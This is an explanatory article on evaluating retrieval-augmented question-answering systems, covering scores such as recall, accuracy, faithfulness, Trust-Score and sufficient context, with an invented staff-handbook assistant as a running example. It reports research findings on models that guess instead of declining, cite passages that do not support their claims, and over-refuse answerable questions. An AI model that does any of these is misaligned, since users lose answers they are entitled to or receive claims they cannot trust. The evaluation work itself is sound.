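# Evaluating the Trustworthiness of Retrieval-Augmented Systems: Faithfulness, Attribution, Refusal, Leakage and Robustness

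## How a retrieval-augmented system answers a question and how it is usually scored

A retrieval-augmented system is a language model that looks up documents for each question and answers from them. The approach is usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a name that goes back to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). The paper's reasons for adding a document search still hold. A language model stores facts in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and answers drawn from these alone are hard to trace to a source or bring up to date. A search also lets the model use private documents that were not in its training data.

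Testers usually score a retrieval-augmented system's search and its answers separately. Neither score shows whether an answer is based on the retrieved documents, for reasons the next section explains.

### From handbook to answer

In this invented example, an employer has an assistant that answers questions from its long staff handbook. An employee asks, "How many days of annual leave do I get, and can I carry any over?"

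Before any question arrives, software turns the handbook into plain text and cuts it into passages. Engineers call these passages chunks and measure them in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) suggests passages of 300 to 500 tokens with an overlap of 10 to 15%, so that text near a cut keeps some of its surroundings. The default in OpenAI's *Vector Stores* is larger, at 800 tokens with 400 overlapping. In the invented handbook, passage 41 gives full-time staff 25 days of annual leave, and passage 43 lets them carry up to five days into the next year.

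The software then builds an index. A keyword index records which words occur in each passage and works well for exact terms such as form numbers. A semantic index stores an embedding for each passage, which is a list of numbers representing its meaning. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so the system can match a question about "holiday" to a passage about "annual leave". Many systems keep both kinds of index.

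The retriever ranks the passages against the employee's question and returns the top *k*, a number the builder chooses. Commercial products add steps. OpenAI's *file search* rewrites the question, splits a complex one into several searches, runs keyword and semantic search, and then reranks the results. A reranker is a slower and more accurate model that compares the question with each candidate passage and reorders the list. Finally, the software places the surviving passages, called the retrieved text, in a prompt with the question and an instruction such as "Answer only from these passages, cite a passage for every statement, and decline if the answer is not there."

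Suppose *k* is 3 and the retriever returns passage 41, passage 44 (how to book leave) and passage 112 (sick leave). Passage 43 ranks fifth, so the retriever leaves it out. The assistant writes: "Full-time staff get 25 days of annual leave (passage 41). You can carry over up to five days (passage 41)."

Both statements match the employer's rules, but the retrieved text doesn't mention carrying leave over. The model produced a common figure that happened to be right and cited a passage about something else.

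### Where errors enter

Errors can already be in the document collection before any software runs. If the collection still holds last year's handbook, the answer will be out of date even if every later stage works perfectly. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating language models, warns that in settings such as banking, a well-grounded answer may still rest on an outdated source or one the person asking had no right to see.

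Splitting documents into passages can destroy an answer. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, cut encyclopedia paragraphs into passages without overlap and discarded very short fragments. With passages of 80 tokens, 23 of 500 test questions lost their answers before retrieval began, so no retriever or model could have recovered them. With passages of 140 tokens, 3 questions lost their answers.

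*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) gives worked examples of failures in the later stages. It uses a pipeline much like the one above and traces each wrong answer to the earliest stage that failed. When the question was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the retriever ranked the passage with the answer too low. The passage referred only to "the country", because splitting the document had separated it from the name. For a question about fundraising by two companies, every top passage was about only one of them. In a comparison of two prison sentences, the retriever found the longer one, but the reranker pushed it below the cut-off, and the answer named the wrong defendant. The model can also fail when it has the right material, or when it has too little. Given passages about a company's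 year that never mentioned fundraising, it answered that the company had raised no funds that December, when it should have declined to answer.

An automatic classifier then attributed about 29% of 832 wrong answers from the same pipeline to splitting, 31% to retrieval, 7% to reranking and 33% to generation. These shares are rough because the classifier agreed with human annotators about the stage only 57.8% of the time, and it tended to attribute errors to the model that the humans attributed to retrieval. On finer error types, it agreed with them only 40.3% of the time. Still, it labelled only 34 of the 832 errors as plain fabrication, compared with 178 as misreadings of the retrieved passages, so a tester who looks only for invented facts would miss most of the errors.

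### The two usual scores

Recall at *k*, the usual score for the search, needs a list of the passages that are relevant to each test question:

$$\text{recall@}k = \frac{\text{relevant passages among the top } k}{\text{all relevant passages}}$$

The leave question has two relevant passages, 41 and 43, and the top three contained one of them, so recall at 3 is 1/2. Suppose three more test questions have one relevant passage each, and the retriever finds it for two of them. Average recall over the four questions is (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.625. A looser measure, hit at *k*, counts a question as a success if the top *k* passages include any relevant one. On the same results it is 3/4 = 0.75. The two measures can differ when a question has more than one relevant passage, so it helps to check which one a published "recall" figure refers to.

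Answer accuracy is the share of test questions that the system answers correctly, judged against reference answers that someone wrote or approved in advance. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reviewed 128 highly cited studies and found that accuracy was by far the most common metric.

Exact match, the strictest measure of correctness, is 1 if the answer and the reference are the same string and 0 otherwise. Token F1 is more lenient and gives credit for shared words. If the reference is "25 days", the correct answer "twenty-five working days" gets an exact match score of 0. One of the answer's three words is in the reference, and one of the reference's two words is in the answer, so F1 is 0.4 (the formula is given below). The wrong answer "20 days" shares one word of two in each direction and gets a higher F1, 0.5. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets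 at Scale* (2025) compared both measures with human judgement and found that they underestimate how well systems answer.

Many testers therefore use a judged match. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which a language model receives the question, the reference and the system's answer, and judges whether the answer is correct. The grading prompt in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) has a separate grade, "not attempted", for replies such as "I don't know". *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses a metric that prompts the judge model twice, swapping the order of the reference and the answer, because the order can affect the result. Each reply is 0, 2 or 4, for no, partial or exact alignment. The score is the average of the two replies divided by 4, so a 4 and a 2 give 0.75.

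If exact match accepts 21 of 50 handbook answers, accuracy is 0.42. If a judge also accepts 12 paraphrases, the same system's accuracy is 33/50, or 0.66. The answer about leave would be among the 33.

### Claims, and the scorers that check them

To see what is wrong with the leave answer, a tester has to split it into claims, which are statements that someone can check on their own. The answer contains two claims, that full-time staff get 25 days and that staff can carry over up to five. Each claim must be worded fully enough to check. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an answer about penguins with a citation attached to the single word "tallest". A tester can't check that word alone and needs the full claim that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world.

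Once an answer has been split into claims, its score is usually the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims. The answer about leave scores 1/2. *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (2026) uses this calculation, with a language model judging each statement. The formula printed by van Duijn and colleagues counts whole outputs instead, so an answer with even one unsupported claim scores 0. This difference alone can lead two papers to report quite different figures for identical answers.

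A scorer is any automatic method that grades answers, for example by deciding whether a claim has support. The scorers that need the least compute measure shared words or the closeness of two embeddings. These methods detect resemblance, which doesn't establish support. For example, "staff get 25 days" and "staff do not get 25 days" share nearly all their words but contradict each other.

An entailment model, or natural language inference (NLI) model, is built to take two texts and output whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. For passage 41, the right output is "supports" for the claim about 25 days and "leaves open" for the claim about carrying leave over. A tester has to decide how to score claims that the passage leaves open. *AuditKIT* fails them along with contradicted claims. If only contradicted claims failed, the invented statement about carrying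 leave over would pass.

An LLM judge is a language model with a prompt that asks it to grade. It can do the same job, and it can also split the answer into claims. It costs more: about a hundred times as much as the smaller scorers in the comparison by Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*

Scorers make mistakes too, and the measures for those mistakes come from information retrieval. Suppose human readers find 20 unsupported claims among 100, and a scorer flags 25 claims, 15 of them rightly. Its precision is the share of its flags that are right, 15/25 = 0.60. Its recall is the share of unsupported claims that it catches, 15/20 = 0.75. F1 combines the two and falls towards the lower one:

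$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

*Inside-Out* (2025) points out that exact match has 100% precision by definition when used to identify correct answers, but its recall can be low because it rejects correct paraphrases.

Many scorers output a number, and the tester has to choose the cut-off. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids that choice. It is the chance that the scorer ranks a randomly chosen supported claim above a randomly chosen unsupported one. Say three supported claims score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two unsupported claims score 0.6 and 0.2. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order (0.4 against 0.6 is the exception), so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Ding and colleagues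 tested one entailment model that reached 0.90 on a set of short answers and 0.53 on a set of long ones, so testers need to check a scorer against human judgement before relying on it.

### True and supported

Whether a claim is true depends on the world, in this case on the employer's current rules. Whether it has support depends only on the retrieved text. All four combinations occur, and the handbook assistant could produce any of them:

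| Claim in the answer | Retrieved text | Current rule | True? | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff get 25 days of leave | Gives 25 days | 25 days | Yes | Yes |
| Staff can carry over up to five days | Nothing on carrying leave over | Up to five days | Yes | No |
| Full-time staff get 22 days of leave | An old edition gives 22 days | 25 days | No | Yes |
| Staff can exchange unused leave for pay | Nothing on pay for unused leave | No such exchange | No | No |

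The carry-over claim may be a lucky guess, or the model may be answering from memory, which means giving information that it learned in training and did not find in the retrieved text. The employee cannot verify the claim from the passages, and if the employer changes the rule, the model may keep giving the old figure. With the claim about 22 days, the model followed its instructions and the fault is in the collection, so a test that checks only whether the passages support the claim will record a success.

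Research on automatic summarisation distinguished early between faithfulness to a source and truth. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) found that more than 70% of single-sentence summaries included content that contradicted the source article or was absent from it. Most of that content was also false, but the models that started from general pretraining had the highest share of true additions. A model that has learned more facts can add more true statements that are not in its source, and a reader who checks only for truth will not notice them.

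### Five properties to measure

Trust in a retrieval-augmented system depends on five properties that the usual scores leave out. Faithfulness is how far the retrieved text supports an answer's claims, whether or not they are true. Attribution is whether each cited passage supports its claim, whether it influenced the claim, and whether the claim keeps its citation when nothing relevant has changed. Refusal correctness means declining only when the retrieved text does not allow an answer, and always declining then. Leakage occurs when the system reveals a document's content, or its presence in the collection, to someone with no right to that information. Robustness is how well the system does on the other four when the questions, the documents or the retrieval differ from those in the test.

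Papers use the word "faithfulness" in two senses. In evaluations of RAG it mostly means support by the text, as above. In research on explaining what models do, an explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses how to define and evaluate this second sense. Wallat and colleagues apply it to citations, calling a citation faithful only if the passage supports the statement and also helped to cause it. A model that already "knows" that Berlin is the capital of Germany can answer from memory and then cite a passage that agrees, and that citation will look the same as one to a passage the model actually used. The grading prompt in *RAG-TESTER* (2026) uses the word in neither sense. Its "faithfulness" item compares the answer with the correct answer, which is closer to accuracy.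 From here on, faithfulness means only support by the retrieved text, and source use means the influence of a cited passage on a claim.

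## Why high recall and high accuracy do not show that answers can be trusted

Suppose the employer tests two versions of the handbook assistant, System A and System B, on the same 100 questions. Both use the same retriever, and for 70 of the questions the retrieved text contains enough information to answer. System A answers all 100 questions. It gets 65 of the 70 right, plus 15 of the other 30 from memory. System B gets 66 of the 70 right and declines to answer the other 30.

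| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with enough text | 65 | 66 |
| Correct, from memory | 15 | 0 |
| Wrong | 20 | 4 |
| Refused | 0 | 30 |
| Accuracy over all 100 questions | 80% | 66% |
| Accuracy over the questions answered | 80% | 94% |

An employer who chose by accuracy would pick System A, which gives five times as many wrong answers. Recall at *k* can't distinguish the two systems because it measures the retriever, which they share. If each of the 100 questions has one relevant passage and the retriever found 70 of those passages, both systems have a recall of 0.70.

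### Accuracy and guessing

Accuracy scores both a refusal and a wrong answer as zero, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) found that the vast majority of the popular language model benchmarks they checked grade this way. Their example is a set of 4,326 short factual questions on which OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than the newer GPT-5-mini. o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini often declined and made far fewer errors. When each question included the scoring rule, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate model, so its lower score had reflected caution rather than a lack of knowledge.

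The same team tried a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered each question twice, compared its two answers, and declined if they disagreed. This reduced wrong answers in every model but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who selects by accuracy would reject the safeguard.

The classic remedy is to subtract a penalty, *L*, for each wrong answer. The scores then become 80 − 20*L* for System A and 66 − 4*L* for System B. A leads when there is no penalty, but B leads by 62 to 60 when *L* = 1 and by 54 to 20 when *L* = 3. The scores are equal at *L* = 14/16 = 0.875, so B is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than seven eighths as much harm as a right answer does good. For a given penalty, a system should answer only when its confidence is above *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. Kalai and colleagues recommend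 stating the penalty in the prompt, because a model can't adjust to a penalty it hasn't been given.

### How much recall predicts

A better retriever would shrink the group of 30, so recall is still worth measuring. How well it predicts answer quality depends on what the tester counts. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) scored retrieved passages by their "nuggets", the facts a good answer should include. These scores reliably predicted how much information the answers covered, though less well in complex pipelines and in those that search repeatedly.

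*ANN Search* (2026) found almost no link between answer quality and a cruder measure of recall. Large collections often use approximate search, which is fast but misses some of the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Recall here is the share of those closest passages that the search returns. Lowering it to as little as 40% hardly changed the quality of answers on three sets of questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions often need facts from two articles, one measure of answer quality was 97% of its full-recall level at 40% recall and 102% at 60%. The closest passages in an index are not always the useful ones, and a model can often answer well without some of them.

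Faithfulness scores can also stay nearly the same when the retrieval method changes. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared several retrieval methods using one prompt, which told the model to use only the retrieved passages and to flag insufficient evidence. Faithfulness ranged from 0.893 to 0.902, with no statistically clear difference between methods. The paper attributes this to the prompt, which is plausible, but the scoring was also lenient. Only claims that contradicted the passages lowered the score, so answers written without any passages scored 0.978.

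### Sufficient context

Accuracy treats the 70 questions and the 30 alike, so a tester who wants to know what a system does with each group has to sort them first. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a definition for sorting them. Retrieved text *C* is sufficient for a question *Q* if some answer *A′* is plausible for *Q* given the information in *C*. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. The text must also answer the question conclusively, so incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory text is insufficient.

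The paper's examples show when a text is sufficient to answer a question. A text that places Ali in Paris is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. A reader may combine facts in the text but may not supply missing ones. For example, a text that gives only the birthplace of Bob's mother, New York, is insufficient to answer where Bob was born.

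This definition of sufficiency needs no reference answer. An entailment test checks whether the text supports a particular answer, whereas sufficiency requires only that the text lead to some answer. A tester can therefore label real employee questions that have no reference answer, and a live system can compute the label before it replies. However, sufficient text may be wrong, such as last year's handbook with its figure of 22 days of leave.

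Joren and colleagues automated the labelling with Gemini 1.5 Pro, using a prompt that contains the definition and one worked example. The model lists the smaller questions that an answer depends on, answers each of them, and then outputs 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient. On 115 cases that people had labelled, it was right 93% of the time. An entailment model that also received the reference answer was right 83% of the time and missed more than a quarter of the sufficient cases. Simply searching the text for the reference answer's wording was right 81% of the time. With so few cases, Gemini's true accuracy could be from about 87% to 96%, and every result that relies on its labels is affected by its errors.

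The cleanest results come from the 115 cases in which people, not the rater, judged whether the text was sufficient. It was sufficient in 63 cases and insufficient in 52.

| Model | Wrong, sufficient text | Wrong, insufficient text | Refused, insufficient text | Correct, insufficient text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% | 23.1% |
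| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% | 9.6% |

Perfect retrieval would not have prevented the errors in the first column. The model may not have caused some of them, since the reference and the source sometimes disagree, but it caused others by failing to combine facts that were all present. The second column shows System A's behaviour, giving a wrong answer when the text called for a refusal.

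The team then used the rater to sort 1,452 questions from three public benchmarks. On two of them, more than half of the text was insufficient. According to the paper's summary, the models answered 35–62% of the insufficient cases correctly. Its detailed figures for the three large commercial models range from 33% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet on questions about recent facts) to 61% (GPT-4o on questions that chain several facts together), and Gemma 2 was as low as 7%. The rate was far lower among the hand-labelled cases because the team had picked those questions to be hard to answer without the text. Public benchmarks ask about facts that a model may well have seen in training, so a tester who uses them will count many remembered answers as successful retrieval.

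Memory is only part of the explanation. Some questions had a yes or no answer, or only two candidates, so a guess could succeed. In others, the text held part of a chain of facts and the model supplied the missing link. The rater and the grader also made mistakes. But the authors think most of the correct answers were to questions the models could answer with no text at all.

These correct answers are also why the team didn't recommend refusing whenever the text is insufficient. Instead, they trained a small statistical model to predict errors from the sufficiency label and the language model's self-rated confidence, and had the system decline to answer when the predicted risk was high. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, although the label added nothing on some combinations of model and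 benchmark.

All the models in that study date from 2024. A follow-up, *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025), also found made-up answers when the retrieved text was insufficient, but it tested only Gemini 1.5 Pro, so it is weak evidence about newer systems. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) provides better evidence because it tested 27 models, including 2026 releases such as Gemma 4. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. For 300 of these, the game's wiki documented the answer only after the document collection's cutoff date, so the retrieved text couldn't contain it. The researchers also checked whether the models could have learned the answers in training. Models could answer from memory, and the right response to the 300 questions was to admit that the answer was missing.

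With one round of retrieval, the models admitted ignorance 56% of the time on average, against 17% with no retrieval. When each model could request up to two more rounds, this fell to 46%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 68.5% to 69.3%. A team that measured only accuracy would have recorded a small improvement. Larger models were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.60 between size and accuracy), but neither size nor release date was significantly linked to admitting ignorance.

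*Sufficient Context* found that retrieval made models refuse less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from refusing 84% of questions without retrieval to 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. These figures cover all questions, including the many that retrieval had made answerable, which models should stop refusing. Thakur and colleagues counted only questions that stayed unanswerable, so the two findings need not conflict. Their measure is the better test of whether retrieval helps a model recognise that information is missing.

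### Trust-Score

*Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) proposes Trust-Score, which uses a tester's knowledge of which questions the text can answer. It is meant to judge the language model alone, so a weak retriever shouldn't lower the score.

Long answers are often scored by counting how many of the reference's claims they contain, which can reward a model for adding claims that the retrieved text doesn't support. Suppose an employee asks which kinds of paid leave the employer offers. The reference lists annual, sick, parental and bereavement leave, but the retrieved text mentions only the first two. A model that keeps to the text can score at most 2/4, while one that adds parental and bereavement leave because most employers offer them scores 4/4. The highest score the first model can get also depends on what the retriever found for each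 question, so an average over the whole test is hard to interpret.

The correction is to drop from the reference every claim that the retrieved text doesn't support. Write *G* for the claims in the reference, *D* for the claims obtainable from the documents and *R* for the claims in the response:

$$\text{usual recall} = \frac{|G \cap R|}{|G|} \qquad\qquad \text{restricted recall} = \frac{|G \cap D \cap R|}{|G \cap D|}$$

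Only annual and sick leave remain in the reference, and both models now score 2/2. The additions from memory no longer raise the score, but they don't lower it here either. The formula also can't detect when a model recalled a claim from training if the documents contain it too, as Song and colleagues acknowledge.

Matching words alone is not enough to decide what belongs in *D*. If a question asks how many state parks Virginia has and the answer is "38", a word search would match a passage that mentions 38 miles of trail. The team therefore ran an entailment model on each match and removed those that failed.

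Trust-Score is the unweighted average of three F1 scores, which measure answer correctness, the decision to answer or refuse, and whether citations support their statements. For answer correctness, the tester adds up restricted recall over the questions that were both answerable and answered. Precision is this total divided by the number of questions answered, and recall is the total divided by the number of answerable questions.

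On the 100 handbook questions, with one reference claim each, System A's total is 65. Its precision is 65/100 and its recall 65/70, for an F1 of 0.76. System B has 66/70 for both, so its F1 is 0.94. The 15 answers from memory that gave A its lead in accuracy now count against its precision. On the second score A gets 0.41, as it never refuses, and B gets 1. If both systems have a citation score of 0.80:

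$$\text{A: } \frac{0.76 + 0.41 + 0.80}{3} \approx 0.66 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } \frac{0.94 + 1 + 0.80}{3} \approx 0.91$$

The order has reversed. The single number still needs its three parts beside it, since a strong one can hide a weak one.

"Answerable" in Trust-Score is a looser standard than sufficient context. A question is answerable if the documents support at least one claim in the reference answer, so the test needs a reference answer, and partial support is enough. In the earlier example about annual leave, the retriever missed the rule on carrying it over. Under Trust-Score, that question would be answerable and the expected response would be a partial answer, but the text would be insufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition. Two testers following published methods could therefore expect opposite responses to the same question.

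The results are now mostly of historical interest, because the models are from 2023 and 2024. On QAMPARI, a benchmark whose questions have many correct answers, the documents supported some part of the reference answer for 29.5% of questions. GPT-4 answered 73.4% of the questions, even though it was instructed to refuse when the documents were insufficient. Under the same instruction, some small open models refused too often, and one refused every question.

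Because prompts worked unevenly, the team also built a training method, Trust-Align. They assembled 19,000 examples, each with a question, its documents, a good response and a flawed one. The good response was a supported answer with citations, or a refusal if the documents had no answer. Training made the model more likely to produce the good response than the flawed one. The method beat the alternatives in 26 of 27 combinations of model and benchmark. A LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters, much smaller than GPT-4, scored 55.3 on QAMPARI against GPT-4's 40.4. It scored slightly lower than GPT-4 on the other two benchmarks, with 69.2 against 69.7 and 46.9 against 49.3. When the team left unanswerable questions out of training, the same model answered every question on one benchmark, and its Trust-Score there dropped by 10 points.

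Thakur and colleagues later retested a Trust-Align model with 3 billion parameters on their Minecraft questions. It declined to answer 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for its base model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. This test had looser rules that allowed answers from memory, but that explains few of the refusals. The retriever had found the passage behind the answer for 91% of the answerable questions, so the model must have declined nearly half of them with that passage in its prompt. Other models in the study had already reached similar trade-offs between answering and refusing. Trust-Align had made the model more cautious without making it much better at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

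### When answering from memory is wanted

Trust-Score counts every answer from memory as a failure, and many people who build these systems would object. Users of a general assistant want the right answer and may not care whether it came from a document or from training. Song and colleagues concede in a footnote that in many applications the model is expected to use its own knowledge, with documents to improve the response, but they studied strict grounding as a separate problem. Under the more permissive ideal in *Sufficient Context*, a system should answer when the text and the model's knowledge are enough together, and decline otherwise.

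Strict grounding can also make a model refuse questions that it could answer from memory. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a compressed Llama model with 8 billion parameters on questions about famous people and places. The model was right 83.7% of the time without documents, when it was allowed to use its own knowledge, and 77.6% of the time when it was given retrieved passages and told to answer only from them. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick had played for, it named the San Francisco 49ers without documents but replied that it had too little information with the retrieved passages. Given true passages on unrelated subjects, it declined to answer in all 147 runs, including on questions it had just answered from memory. The six-point gap in accuracy is uncertain because the test had only 37 distinct questions and the instructions differed between conditions. The refusals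 are clear, however, and would be a serious fault in a general assistant.

The objection is right about such products, but Fasolino also notes that the questions concerned well-known subjects, and that results would differ for facts outside the training data. An employer's handbook is full of such facts. A model can't have learned this employer's rules from public text, so a right answer from memory is luck. System A gives 30 answers from memory, half of them wrong, and the employee can't tell which ones are wrong.

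The choice between the two standards can enter the arithmetic directly. Let *v* be the worth of a correct answer from memory, where a correct answer with support in the text is worth 1. With *L* again as the penalty for a wrong answer, System A scores 65 + 15*v* − 20*L* and System B scores 66 − 4*L*. System A is the better choice only if

$$L < \frac{15v - 1}{16}$$

For a trivia assistant, *v* may be close to 1, and A is the better choice as long as the penalty for an error is below 0.875. If an answer that nobody can check is worth half as much, that limit falls to about 0.41. For the handbook assistant, *v* is close to 0, and B is the better choice even with no penalty for errors. These values are judgements about the product, and whoever is responsible for it should settle them before anyone sees the results.

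Even if answers from memory are allowed, System A should have declined some of the questions it answered. Suppose a third version answers the 15 questions it can answer correctly from memory and declines the other 15. Its accuracy is 80%, the same as A's, but it gives 5 wrong answers where A gives 20. Under the permissive standard, a system still has to detect when neither the documents nor its memory can supply the answer, and the 27 models in *DeclineCraft* did this only about half the time.

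The prompt must also match the standard used to judge the answers. When Thakur and colleagues tried another benchmark's instruction to answer only from the supplied text, models declined many questions they could have answered. Declining such questions is a fault in an assistant that is allowed to answer from memory, but in the handbook assistant it is a fault only when the retrieved text contained the answer.

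## Building the test set and fixing the right response to each question

Before writing any questions, a tester should write down what the system is for and whether it may answer from memory. The invented handbook assistant needs only a few rules. It answers only from the handbook and related policies, cites a passage for every statement, and declines questions that those documents don't answer or that are on other subjects. It never draws on a document that the person asking isn't allowed to open. Each rule needs test questions that could catch the assistant breaking it.

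### Question types and right responses

These rules lead to at least eight types of question. The examples are invented, like the handbook.

| Type | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable from one passage | How many days of annual leave do full-time staff get? | 25 days, citing passage 41 |
| Answerable only by combining passages | I work full time and have seven unused days. How many days can I take next year? | 30 days (25 new days plus the five that carry over), citing passages 41 and 43 |
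| On topic but absent from the collection | Can I exchange unused leave for pay? | Reply that the documents don't cover this |
| Off topic | Which country hosted the 1998 World Cup? | Decline and explain what the assistant is for |
| False premise | Why can staff carry over only three days? | Correct the premise: the limit is five days, citing passage 43 |
| Conflicting documents | How much notice must I give before taking leave? (The handbook requires two weeks, the current managers' guide four.) | Give both rules with their sources and suggest asking the personnel office |
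| Outdated document | How many days of leave do full-time staff get this year? (The collection also holds an old edition, with 22 days.) | 25 days, from the current edition |
| Document the user may not see | What is my manager's salary band? (Only personnel staff may open the pay file.) | The same reply as for absent information |

The salary question has to specify who is asking, since personnel staff should get an answer and other employees should not. A refusal that mentions the pay file leaks the fact that the file exists. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) tests workplace assistants with ten types of question, including conflicts and absent information, but it has no type for documents a user may not see, so a tester who starts from this set has to add one.

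When documents disagree, the right response depends on the reason. According to *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a system should prefer the newer source if the other is out of date, summarise both sides neutrally if opinions or research findings differ, and disregard a source that is probably false. People have to read the passages to tell which case applies. For a question about when Toyota first appeared, search snippets gave dates from 1933 to 1955, but the full articles were about different events. Two annotators therefore labelled each question independently and settled their disagreements, and a third reviewed the result. Web searches returned false information for only 5 of the 458 questions, so a tester who wants to include that case will probably have to plant a false document.

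Published methods differ on how a system should respond to ambiguous questions. Suppose an employee asks "How much leave do I get?" without mentioning whether they work full time. *CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) labels a request for clarification as the right response. Cattan and colleagues want a single reply that covers the possibilities. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) accepts a refusal, a request for clarification or a balanced answer. A reply that gave both the full-time and the part-time figure would therefore fail under the *CoverSynth* labels but pass under the other two methods. The tester has to choose one rule and record it beside the question.

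### Collecting questions from users

A new system has no logs of real questions, but a tester can ask its future users for some. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, asked students at a Warsaw university faculty what they had recently needed to know, and got 322 distinct questions from 89 people. They compared these with 1,851 questions that Google's Gemini Notebook generated from the faculty's documents. The students' questions averaged 6.8 words, against 15.7 for the generated ones. Every generated question had a fixed source page, but 49% of the students' questions did not, because they needed live data or personal details or were too vague.

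The difference affected the decision about whether to add keyword search to semantic search. On the generated questions, adding it raised hit at 5 from 0.849 to 0.896. On the 165 student questions with a source page, the score was 0.545 without keyword search and 0.527 with it, so the addition brought no benefit, and each search took 2.70 seconds instead of 1.57. A program that returned the five most popular pages for every question would also have scored 0.545.

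*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) also found that systems did worse on human-written questions than on generated ones. The two kinds of question produced more similar rankings when the systems differed in retrieval settings than when they differed in language model. Generated questions are therefore a safer guide to tuning a retriever than to choosing a model, though the Warsaw results show that they can be misleading for retriever tuning too.

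Human-written questions can still be too easy to be useful. On one public benchmark, Sharma and colleagues found that every retrieval system they tested located all the source documents for 91% of the human-written questions, so those questions couldn't separate good retrievers from bad ones. The figure was 12% for the questions they generated themselves. A sensible plan is to use real questions to learn what people ask and how they word it, and to generate more questions of the types missing from the survey.

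### Generating answerable questions

Ragas' *Testset Generation for RAG* describes how a widely used open-source toolkit generates questions from a tester's own documents. The software splits the documents into passages, extracts names and key phrases from each, and links passages that share them. It then creates scenarios, each combining one or more passages with a question length and style. A language model turns each scenario into a question and a reference answer. In the handbook, passages 41 and 43 both mention annual leave, so the software could link them and produce the question about seven unused days. The test set also keeps the source passages, which the tester needs to measure recall.

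This method can favour some systems over others. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) warns that if the generator finds related documents by semantic similarity, a retriever that also uses semantic similarity may find them more easily. A tester comparing keyword search with semantic search should include questions from another source.

### Generating unanswerable questions

A question that is on topic but has no answer in the collection is harder to produce, because a model writing from a document tends to ask about what is there. Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (2024), in *ELOQ*, get around this by making the model invent claims:

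1. A language model lists the main claims in one document, such as the handbook's chapter on annual leave.
2. The software hides a third of the claims and the model guesses what they were. It does the same with the other thirds, and repeats the whole process for several rounds, so that guesses replace the original claims.
3. The model deletes any guess that the document supports after all.
4. It writes a question about each remaining guess and discards any question that the document answers.

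For the leave chapter, the model might generate the assumption that staff can take leave in half-days and turn it into the question "Can I take annual leave in half-days?" Such questions closely resemble their source document. Five search methods ranked it in their top ten results for 75–85% of the questions, so a system that answers whenever it finds a similar document will often fail.

UAEval4RAG, by Peng, Choubey and colleagues, generates test requests in two ways. The first covers false premises, missing details, nonsense, unsafe requests and requests for a format the system can't handle, such as a photo. The software picks a random passage, has a model write a request that fits the definition of the type and explain why it fits, then prompts the model to verify the result. The second covers information missing from the collection. The software extracts key phrases from the collection,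 finds recent news articles about them, and has a model write a question and answer from each article. It then searches the collection and keeps the question only if no retrieved passage contains the answer.

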